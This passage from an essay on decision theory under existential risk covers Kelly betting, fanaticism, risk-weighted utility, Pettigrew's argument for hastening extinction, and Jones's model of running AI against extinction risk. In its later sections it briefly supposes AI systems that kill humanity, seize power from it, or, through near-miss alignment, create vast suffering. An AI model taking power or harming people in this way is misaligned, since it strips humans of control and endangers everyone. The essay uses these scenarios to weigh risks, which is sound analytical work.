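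The economist Paul Samuelson made this objection in a 1979 paper mentioned in Dubach's *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*. He argued that even someone with many years of betting ahead should not aim for the highest average logarithm of wealth. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* reaches a similar view. It reviews the usual defences of Kelly betting, including the argument from repeated bets, and concludes that the best of them rely on logarithmic value. Kelly betting maximises expected value for someone who values wealth logarithmically, but someone whose value is linear has no reason to adopt it merely because the bets repeat. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* accepts this consequence and defends betting everything when the edge is certain, while allowing that more realistic conditions push a bettor back towards ordinary caution.

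Repetition does matter when the bets are separate. Suppose the world could be split into 10,000 independent parts, each staked once at Cowen's odds. The mean outcome would still be 1.02, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.01, and the chance of ending up worse off would be about 2%. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* calls this ensemble averaging and recommends it wherever it is possible.

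In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao bases a general case for risk-neutrality on long series of decisions. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for 10,000 modest, unrelated choices. Cowen's game is also a series, but each round stakes all the earlier winnings, so consistently maximising expected value makes the result more extreme. A moderately risk-averse person would find ten rounds together less appealing than a single round.

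A civilisation also cannot stake just 2% of itself on an event that kills everyone. If the only choices are to stake nothing (f = 0) or everything (f = 1), someone who maximises the expected logarithm must refuse the bet, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But she must then also refuse any bet with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, whatever the prize. And since extinction is possible whatever we do, all her options score minus infinity. Taleb and colleagues met this difficulty when they treated ruin as infinitely bad.

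### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, would accept a much smaller risk than 49%. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

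In Cowen's terms, if the answers add a fraction g to the value of the future, a risk-neutral person accepts a risk q as long as (1 − q)(1 + g) is above 1. At q = 0.02, g must be a little over 2%. A prize that doubled the future's value would justify a Faust parameter of 50% for a risk-neutral person and 29% for someone whose utility is the square root of the future's value. So a Faust parameter of 0.02 could come from either a modest estimate of the prize or a grand estimate combined with strong risk aversion.

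Some readers took Aaronson's Faust parameter for his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he put the chance that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it would play such a role in saving humanity at a similar or even higher figure. He had long thought the risk of existential catastrophe this century from nuclear war, climate change and other such threats was much higher than 2%. On those figures, AI is at least about as likely to save humanity as to end it, so its other benefits can tip the balance, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". A reader with the same Faust parameter who puts the chance of doom at 30%, as one of his commenters did, should reach the opposite conclusion.

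Aaronson also drew a lesson from nuclear power, arguing that activists who were certain they were protecting the world had made it dependent on fossil fuels. The blogger Scott Alexander responded in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He agreed that technology has been a great bet and that blocking it has often done harm, but he objected to the size of the stake. Most technologies fail in limited ways, and a society that loses one such bet can make the next. Developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, which a Kelly bettor never does, however good the odds.

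Alexander's argument is shaky as decision theory. He asked his readers to suppose that every extra dollar is worth as much as the last, but the Kelly rule does not follow under that assumption. His conclusion needs other support, such as a ceiling on value or a judgement that the odds are bad.

The comparison with nuclear power still holds after this correction. A society can survive a reactor accident and learn from it. The same could be true of AI development if each new system is only slightly stronger than the last and developers study it before going on. They would then be making many small bets and could raise the stake as results came in. This depends on dangerous systems giving some warning while failure is still survivable. Otherwise, the first serious failure could end civilisation, and working in small steps would not have reduced the stake.

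### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize that would make a gamble with that probability of winning better than the sure good. Risk-neutrality with unbounded value is fanatical. The square-root curve and Bob's squaring of probabilities are also fanatical, although both lead a person to refuse Cowen's bet. A fanatical theory can refuse that bet because it only has to accept the gamble for some large enough prize, which may be more than a doubling.

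That makes it easier to accept than it sounds, and Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* argues that we should accept it. Someone who rejects it faces three problems. First, they must give up either transitivity (if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C) or a weak principle that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of success. Second, their judgements must either change sharply with tiny differences in probability or vary between gambles with the same structure. Third, they must sometimes make a judgement that they know they would reverse if they learned more, even about distant events that their choice cannot affect.

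Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reach a similar impasse in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, but are less firm about how to resolve it. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks like an excellent trade. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹.

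Anyone who approves of the whole sequence is reckless, in the paper's terms, because they give up a sure good for almost no chance of an enormous one. Anyone who stops partway is timid, because they turn down a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to approve of every step but disapprove of the result, which means denying transitivity.

A person can refuse Cowen's bet without taking a side in any of this. They can turn down a 49% chance of ruin for a doubling and still accept a 0.1% chance of ruin for a future ten times as good. The paradox applies to someone who justifies refusing with a general theory. If the theory is that value has an upper limit, then a civilisation at 99.9% of that limit must decline the 0.1% risk no matter what it would gain. This seems to me the more bearable drawback when the gamble is single and irreversible, but it would make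 a rich and happy civilisation extremely conservative.

### What the rest of the universe contributes

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney (2018) looks for a rule that demands less than maximising expected value but still gives firm advice about ordinary risks. He starts from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The first ticket does worse on heads, but it offers the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of at least $2. Hardly anyone thinks it rational to choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that every other choice is permissible.

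When Cowen's bet is taken alone, neither playing nor refusing dominates the other, because playing gives a better chance of a world worth 2 while refusing gives a better chance of a world worth at least 1, so either choice would be allowed.

The result is different for people who care about the total value of the universe, because they are very unsure what that total is. Tarsney's basic case is a gamble that saves two lives or causes one death, with equal probability. The total is the gamble's outcome plus an unknown background value. For any total x, the gamble lifts the total past x if it succeeds and the background was up to 2 below x. It drops the total below x if it fails and the background was up to 1 above x. If the background's probability distribution is wide enough to be nearly flat over such short distances, the background is about twice as likely to be in the first range as in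 the second. The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching any given total, so it dominates doing nothing.

The background need not be very wide. Tarsney supposes that an agent is 95% sure the background lies within 500 lives of its centre, with exponentially thinning tails. The gamble causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p. It has the higher expected value if p is above 0.25, and it dominates if p is above about 0.2523, so a risk-averse agent may refuse the gamble despite its higher expected value only when p falls between those two figures. Risk aversion has more room when the expected gain comes from tiny chances of vast payoffs, because for a given background there is a probability below which no payoff, however large, makes the gamble dominant.

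By the same calculation, playing Cowen's bet, with a 51% chance of gaining 1 and a 49% chance of losing 1, dominates only if the background's scale parameter is above 1/ln(0.51/0.49), or about 25 times the value at stake. The agent's 95% range would have to extend about 75 Earths' worth of value in each direction. A range that wide is not absurd for someone who thinks the universe may be full of other civilisations. If the scale were 1,000 times the value of Earth, Tarsney's rule would require the agent to play the first six rounds. After six wins, with 64 Earths at stake, the seventh round would be optional.

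All this depends on the background being independent of the gamble. A retirement saver's other assets, for example, don't vanish if one fund fails. If "it all disappears" means that Earth disappears and distant civilisations carry on, the background is independent. If it means that everything disappears, no background remains and it is permissible to refuse the bet. An AI catastrophe could be of either kind, depending on whether the AI would stay on Earth or spread through space and displace whatever it met.

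### When the future has no average

Every calculation so far has assumed that the value of the future has an average that can be raised. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that it probably has no average for people who add up value impartially across all times and places.

The problem first appeared in a hypothetical gamble called the Pasadena game. Its payoffs alternate between gains and losses that grow as their probabilities shrink, and the terms of its expected value are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Adding these terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no particular expected value. Nobody has to play the Pasadena game, but Wilkinson argues that we may already be in a similar gamble.

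He imagines humanity spreading into isolated clusters, each of which may found new clusters or die out. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, a few histories last extraordinarily long. When the two are equally likely, the probability density of a total value v falls off in proportion to 1/(v√v). Multiplying by v to calculate the average leaves 1/√v, and the sum of that over larger and larger values grows without limit. Since the lives in those clusters might be good or bad, the expected value has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, so it is undefined. The model may well be wrong, but if there is any probability above zero that it is right, the expected value of the whole future is undefined too. Expected value then can't rank any option against any other, including survival against extinction.

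A person could avoid this problem by adopting a value curve that flattens for very large goods and very large harms, which means being risk-averse about good futures and risk-seeking about bad ones. Wilkinson sees this as a surprising argument for sensitivity to risk, but he doesn't much like it, because our attitude to risk would then depend on an accident of cosmology. He proposes instead comparing two options at each matching point in their probability distributions, such as the median of one with the median of the other. He then averages the differences, leaving out an equal sliver of probability at each end, and takes the limit of that average as the slivers shrink to zero. For ordinary gambles, this method agrees with expected value.

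Wilkinson's method can give a different answer from Bankman-Fried's on Cowen's bet. In the balanced cluster model, if good futures are likelier than bad ones, doubling the value of every future multiplies the chance of exceeding any very high level by only √2. But the bet leaves only a 51% chance of having a future at all. Playing therefore multiplies the chance of an extremely valuable future by 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, so the method favours refusing. If the second Earth's history is instead independent of the first's, two Earths have about twice the chance of producing such a future. The multiplier is then about 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, and the method favours playing.

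## A risk-averse donor and the worst possible futures

In Cowen's bet, the worst result was that everything would disappear, but some futures could be worse than that. If a small group of rulers enslaved billions of people and kept them in pain for a billion years, it might have been better for humanity to die out first. Extinction then falls in the middle of the range of outcomes, and choosing it eliminates the spread, since nothing good or bad can follow. A sufficiently risk-averse person might therefore prefer extinction to survival, even if survival has the higher expected value.

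In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew draws this conclusion for longtermists, people who give priority to the long-run future. He presents it as a puzzle about choosing under uncertainty and leaves open whether we should accept it or give up one of the premises. The argument uses the same kind of risk weighting as Bob, who squares the probability of the better outcome, but it requires the general form of the theory.

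### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory values a gamble from the bottom up. The chooser is sure to get at least the worst outcome, so its value counts in full. Each step up to a better outcome then adds something, but only in proportion to a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far. Rank the outcomes from the worst, with utility u₁, to the best, with utility uₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting outcome k or better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

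REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The risk function r turns probabilities into weights and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with Bob's r(p) = p², unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability, so the chooser is risk-averse.

Pettigrew's first example is a choice between 30 units of some good for certain and an even chance of 100 units or none, where every unit is worth as much as the last. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 units. But Bob values it at only 25, just as he values the coin flip for $100 at only $25, so he takes the 30.

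No value curve fits both of the Allais choices described earlier, and a table makes the reason easier to see. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets them out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
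| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People usually prefer B to A and C to D. But A and C differ only on tickets 1–89, as do B and D. If we score $0 at 0, $5 million at 1 and $1 million at v, preferring B to A requires 0.11v to be more than 0.10, while preferring C to D requires it to be less.

Bob can have both preferences. If v is 0.5, he values B at 0.5 and A at 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.495. He values C at 0.10² = 0.01 and D at 0.11² × 0.5, or about 0.006. Tickets 1–89 matter to him because they determine whether ticket 100 is the only way to end up with nothing.

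### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. He measures value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness, and assumes that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. Each of the two long futures contains ten billion people at a time for a billion years. The last column of the table shows how much each future counts for a donor whose risk function is r(p) = p^1.5.

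| Future | Value | Probability | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

Either gift changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so a risk-neutral donor chooses the Happy Future Fund. Her gift adds about a billion years of very happy life on average. If the same money could save a hundred young children, it would add only about 7,000 years of life.

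With the exponent of 1.5, the donor's ranking reverses, putting the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last. The happy future loses more than 99% of its weight because it is so unlikely, while the miserable future's weight increases by half. The donor dislikes risk in how the world turns out, which is different from disliking the chance that her own gift achieves nothing.

This donor isn't unusually risk-averse. She values an even chance of 100 or nothing at about 35, so she would take the gamble in Pettigrew's first example, whereas Bob takes the sure 30. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. The ratio is less than two for this donor and three for Bob.

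The argument is easier to follow with larger probabilities. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of extinction, worth 0, a 9% chance of a good future, worth +1, and a 1% chance of a terrible one, worth −1. The expected value is 0.09 − 0.01 = +0.08. Bob starts from −1, adds 0.99² for the 99% chance of doing at least as well as extinction, and adds 0.09² for the 9% chance of the good future, which gives −1 + 0.9801 + 0.0081, or about −0.012. He would therefore prefer certain extinction, which is worth 0. As in the choice about a world government, he prefers the option with no spread despite its lower mean.

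This result depends mostly on the low chance of the good future. If survival were certain and the odds between good and terrible stayed at nine to one, Bob would value the future at −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62 and would prefer survival to extinction. He would therefore cut the risk of extinction from 90% to zero if he could. But a cut from 90% to 88% makes the future slightly worse by his weighting. A government able to remove the whole risk and a donor able to reduce it only slightly could therefore act in opposite ways, even if both shared Bob's values and attitude to risk.

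Pettigrew's own figures have the same weakness. He reports that his result holds for any probability of near-term extinction and for larger or smaller effects of the gift. But if the long happy future had a 1% chance and the miserable one a 1 in 10,000 chance, which keeps the ratio at 100 to 1, the donor with the exponent of 1.5 would support the Happy Future Fund.

### Replies to the argument

An obvious objection is that this result discredits risk weighting. Much of the theory's appeal is that it fits ordinary choices such as Allais's. But most people would find it absurd even to ask whether we should end humanity to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of dystopia when a wonderful future is 100 times as likely. If the theory implies that we should, it no longer fits ordinary judgement.

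Its defenders can point out that risk-neutrality doesn't fit ordinary judgement here either, since it requires the donor to let a hundred children die for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. Ordinary people may also be rejecting Pettigrew's values rather than his weights, because he counts only pleasure and pain. Art, science and other achievements could make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse, but they would have to make it much better to change the result. The Quiet End Foundation still wins if the happy future is worth 2.5 times as much with an exponent of 1.5, or about eight times as much with an exponent of 1.6.

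Pettigrew is less persuaded by the argument that people want humanity to continue, or that we owe its continuation to those who came before us. Pettigrew replies that these people want, or wanted, humanity to continue in a good condition, and the miserable future would go against that wish too. This is a fair answer. The absurd conclusion is evidence that at least one of the premises is false, but it doesn't show which one.

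Another objection is that the terrible future is much less likely than Pettigrew assumes. The possibility of suicide offers some protection, and rulers with enough control to prevent it would have little reason to keep people miserable. But people often keep living in terrible conditions out of hope, attachment to others or instinct. Indifference could also cause vast suffering without any cruelty. Pettigrew notes that the lives of farm animals have become much worse as their numbers have grown, even while human welfare has risen, and future people might treat artificial minds with the same indifference.

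This objection requires only a modest change in the numbers. If the chance of the miserable future is 1 in 200 million, one-twentieth of Pettigrew's figure, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice for a donor with an exponent of 1.5 or, like Bob, 2. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of twenty, so even a donor who accepts every other premise has little reason to act on the conclusion.

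Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that even someone determined to avoid the terrible future has better options than extinction. Work against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming can turn terrible futures into tolerable ones. In the example with larger probabilities, moving the terrible future's 1% probability to extinction raises Bob's valuation from −0.012 to 0.0081, while moving it to the good future raises it to 0.01. Improving terrible futures is likewise better than replacing them with extinction under any attitude to risk, provided the two kinds of work are equally effective.

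They also doubt that anyone could bring about human extinction peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children. The realistic routes are war, engineered disease, climate catastrophe or a reckless rush to advanced AI, and each of these could leave survivors in a miserable world. For example, an AI might take power from humanity without wiping it out. These points defeat the practical recommendation but don't resolve the theoretical puzzle, because Bob still prefers certain extinction to the gamble of survival.

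### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Pettigrew also argues that even a risk-neutral donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. If she falls, they all fall. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone making a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so a donor acting on their behalf should be cautious whatever her own attitude to risk.

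Pettigrew is adapting a principle from Buchak's *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*. Under this principle, we use another person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strict, because a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious would then determine which attitude we use.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh instead argue that the climbers' leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also covers cases that are awkward for Pettigrew, such as a doctor who performs a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient. The doctor may not know how cautious the patient is, but most people would say the consent is enough.

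Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who they will be. Suppose a woman can either have a child in her turbulent twenties or wait and have a different child in her settled thirties. The first child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up risk-averse. The second is certain to be fairly content, and will grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, respecting that child's attitude to risk means she should have made the other choice. Pettigrew can avoid this problem if every population that might exist would reject the risk, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition holds.

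Mogensen finds a related problem in combining different people's attitudes to risk. A donor could add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply risk weights to the totals. Or she could work out each person's own risk-weighted prospects and add those up. For a fixed group of people, the two methods always agree under ordinary expected utility, but they can differ under risk weighting. Respecting each person's attitude seems to require the second method. But the argument for extinction depends on people who will exist only if humanity survives. They have no level of welfare in the outcomes where it doesn't, so their prospects can't be calculated.

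The two methods can disagree even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) proves that risk weighting forces a choice between two principles that both seem hard to deny. One is to choose what everyone affected prefers, and the other is to avoid an option that is sure to turn out worse. The Allais tickets provide an example close to one of Mogensen's. Cat and Dan both square their probabilities, and the numbers are units of welfare.

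| Option | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Cat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| F | Dan | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| G | Cat | 50.2 | 100.2 | 0.2 | 49.7 |
| G | Dan | 0.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 0.8 |

Both of them prefer F, but G produces 0.4 more total welfare whichever ticket comes up and spreads it at least as equally. A donor must therefore either override their unanimous preference or choose a result that she knows will be worse.

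Pettigrew accepts that a utilitarian should override the preference. He replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that the donor owes people a justification for the attitude to risk she uses, but not for the resulting choice, because each of them was considering only their own welfare while she is considering the total. This is consistent, but if she may adopt Cat and Dan's attitude and then do what neither of them wants, it is hard to see how adopting it respects them. The stronger conclusion therefore looks much less secure than the one about a donor who is risk-averse herself.

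### Putting suffering first

A risk-neutral person can reach similar priorities. In the earlier example, there is a 9% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of a terrible one. If she thinks the terrible future is ten times as bad as the good one is good, the expected value of survival is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01. It is negative because of how much she thinks suffering matters.

Views of this kind are called downside-focused, because in practice they prioritise making bad outcomes less likely. They focus mainly on suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. For example, if a civilisation spread across the galaxy and 99% of its members lived wonderful lives while 1% lived in agony, most moral views would count that future as very good, even though the 1% could outnumber everyone who has ever lived.

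A case from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh shows how risk aversion differs from concern about suffering. There is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias. A utopian planet is worth 100, a dystopian one −100, and an empty one 0. Humanity can die out now and leave a civilisation to develop on another planet. Or it can wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent that civilisation from arising before humanity itself dies out.

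Bob thinks the gamble is not worth taking on either planet, but he values dying out now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, so he prefers to die out now and leave the other planet to face the gamble. Waiting is worse for him because it adds a 50% chance that both planets end up empty, and this middle outcome takes more weight from the best result than from the worst. A risk-neutral person who counts a dystopia as three times as bad as Bob does would wait. For her, dying out now is worth 70 − 90 = −20, while waiting is worth −10 because it halves the chance that the other planet faces the gamble.

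Even a strongly downside-focused person has reasons not to favour extinction in practice. A war or pandemic would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild with harsher values and then spread into space anyway. Most people want humanity to survive, so someone who is unsure of her own moral views or needs others' cooperation does better to look for work that both sides can support. Preventing a particular source of suffering within an otherwise good future is an example. Work on AI could be another, but there the two sides may disagree.

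### Alignment that almost succeeds

Alignment is the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. If it fails completely, a powerful AI might pursue something unrelated to human concerns, such as making paperclips, and kill everyone in the process. That would be a catastrophe on almost any view, but an AI with no interest in minds might create few of them, so the resulting universe could contain little suffering. An AI with nearly the right goals would care about minds and might create many, so its mistakes could be much worse.

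MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks...*, asked other forum users how they weighed this danger. The discussion covered several ways a near miss could go wrong. A programmer's sign error could turn "minimise suffering" into "maximise suffering", which couldn't happen in a system with no concept of suffering. A rival AI could threaten to torture people to extract concessions from an AI that cares about them, but the threat would be pointless against one that doesn't. An AI with partly human values might also create huge populations and neglect some of them.

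A safety researcher posting as steve2152 compared alignment to throwing darts. The bullseye is a future that people would want, some other parts of the board are terrible futures, and missing the board scores zero. If developers would otherwise miss the board, better aim could do harm by landing the dart on a terrible part. But steve2152 thought they would hit the board anyway, because every developer wants an AI to do roughly what they ask, and obvious techniques can achieve that much. Safety research would then move the dart from the outer parts towards the bullseye.

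Some invented numbers show how much depends on the starting point. Suppose that 1% of near misses are terrible.

| Case | Misses the board | Near miss | Bullseye | Chance of a terrible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total misses common, no safety work | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Total misses common, with safety work | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.30% |
| No total misses, no safety work | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.95% |
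| No total misses, with safety work | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.80% |

If the dart often misses the board completely, safety work doubles the chance of a terrible future and quadruples the chance of a good one. Suppose a good future is worth +1, a terrible one −1 and everything else 0. A risk-neutral person welcomes the change, and so does Bob, whose valuation rises from about −0.0005 to 0.034. Someone who counts the terrible future as 200 times as bad does not welcome it, because her expected value falls from −0.25 to −0.40. If the dart always hits the board, all three support the work.

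MichaelStJules doubted that this settles the matter. An AI's goals can resemble ours to any degree, so if moving them closer to ours is dangerous when they are very different, it may also be dangerous when they are more similar. In the table, the share of near misses that are terrible might grow as the goals get closer to ours. If safety work raised that share from 1% to 2%, the chance of a terrible future in the last row would be 1.6% instead of 0.80%, which is worse than doing nothing.

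The leading AI systems built since then have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can discuss happiness and suffering fluently. That makes it more plausible that an AI's goals would at least involve human concepts, as steve2152 expected. But we can't infer much from it about whether near misses become more or less dangerous as they get closer.

Developers can also choose what kind of AI to build. Another participant in the thread mentioned hyperexistential separation, which means designing an AI so that no small error could give it goals that would lead to something worse than extinction. One way would be to build an AI for a limited task, without a complete account of human values. According to steve2152, safety research includes deciding whether to give an AI the full range of human values at all, and researchers might conclude that nobody should try. MichaelStJules replied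 that this research is hard to separate in practice from attempts to build such an AI, because studying how machines could learn human values might help someone else build the riskier kind of system.

MichaelStJules and steve2152 came close to agreeing about particular projects. Both saw value in studying what a sign error would do, for example, although MichaelStJules worried that even useful findings could have unpredictable effects once published. They still disagreed about the field's technical work as a whole. MichaelStJules thought much of it might reduce one kind of catastrophe by making another more likely, whereas steve2152 thought most of it was helpful on some reasonable views and harmless on the rest.

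## Jones's planner: economic growth against extinction

Nobody has observed the futures compared so far, so their values had to be invented. But part of the comparison can start from data, because governments already put a price on small risks of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs that price against the living standards that AI might bring.

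Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how many years to run a powerful AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years. Each year it runs carries a fixed chance that the AI kills everyone. To simplify the algebra, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive as soon as the planner chooses. Either everyone dies immediately, or people live at the higher level of consumption forever.

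### When to switch the AI off

Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and T the number of years the AI runs. Consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c, and death has a value of zero, the planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c).

The size of the population and the length of the future multiply this whole expression, so they don't affect the choice of T.

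Running the AI for slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is a chance δ of losing u(c). The benefit is extra consumption of g × c, and each unit of that is worth u′(c), the slope of the value curve. The planner therefore continues while g × c × u′(c) is greater than δ × u(c), and stops when

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old, who may have 40 years left, at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption was about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

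With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. With a 2% risk, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so the planner never switches the AI on.

A planner who valued every extra dollar equally would never switch AI off at a 1% risk, because average consumption, counting the dead as consuming nothing, would keep growing by about 9% a year. This is Cowen's game with no last round, and Jones's planner avoids it only because each extra dollar of consumption is worth less than the one before.

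### Constant relative risk aversion

Jones uses a family of value curves that economists call constant relative risk aversion. A person with such a curve would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid a gamble over, say, a fifth of it, whether they were rich or poor. The coefficient gamma (γ) sets how fast the curve flattens. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. The square-root curve used earlier belongs to this family, with a gamma of 0.5.

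If c is a multiple of present American consumption, and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, the curves are:

- u(c) = 6 + ln c for γ = 1
- u(c) = 7 − 1/c for γ = 2
- u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for γ = 3

The first curve rises without limit, though slowly. The second approaches a ceiling of 7, because 1/c shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. A year today is already worth 6, so higher consumption could raise its value by at most a sixth. With a gamma of 3, the most it could add is a twelfth. Every gamma above 1 produces a ceiling like this.

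The planner stops when v(c) reaches 10. With a gamma of 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, so this happens when consumption has risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With a gamma of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, so it happens when consumption has risen by only 57%. The table gives Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk, except for the last column, which is calculated from his curves.

| Gamma | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction | Expected value of a year (6 without AI) |
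|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 6.70 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 6.08 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 6.04 |

With a 2% yearly risk, all three planners stop at once.

The planner with a gamma of 1 gives up a certain value of 6 for a two-in-three chance of 10 and a one-in-three chance of nothing. This raises the mean by 12% and takes the spread from zero to very large. The planner accepts the gamble because it is risk-neutral about value, but Bob would refuse. Bob squares the chance of survival, which turns e^(−δT) into e^(−2δT), the same effect as doubling the yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 1%, he therefore behaves exactly like Jones's planner at 2% and leaves the AI off, whatever his gamma.

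Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", which is a serious weakness when gamma is 1 because the planner's choice depends heavily on them. At a yearly risk of 1.6%, the planner runs the AI for two and a half years instead of 40. At 0.5%, the planner runs it for 140 years, and the total chance of extinction rises to 50% because the longer run outweighs the lower yearly risk.

The invented figures matter less for cautious planners. With a gamma of 2, the planner never accepts a total risk above about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk. With a gamma of 3, the limit is about 2.9%. If the yearly risk is small, the planner runs the AI for longer, but because value has a ceiling, further growth soon isn't worth even a small risk. Someone who accepts the rest of the model can therefore reject a 10% chance of extinction without knowing how the risk builds up over time.

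### Infinite growth

In Jones's second model, the planner either deploys the AI permanently or never does, and deployment carries a one-time risk of killing everyone at the start instead of a yearly risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones asks how large the initial risk can be before the planner refuses to deploy the AI. In his most extreme case, which he calls a singularity, the AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

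| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For a planner with a gamma of 2, infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%. People are already at six-sevenths of the ceiling on utility, so one-seventh is left to gain. Once Jones discounts later years, ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, leaving one-fourteenth, or 7.1%. If gamma is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher gamma.

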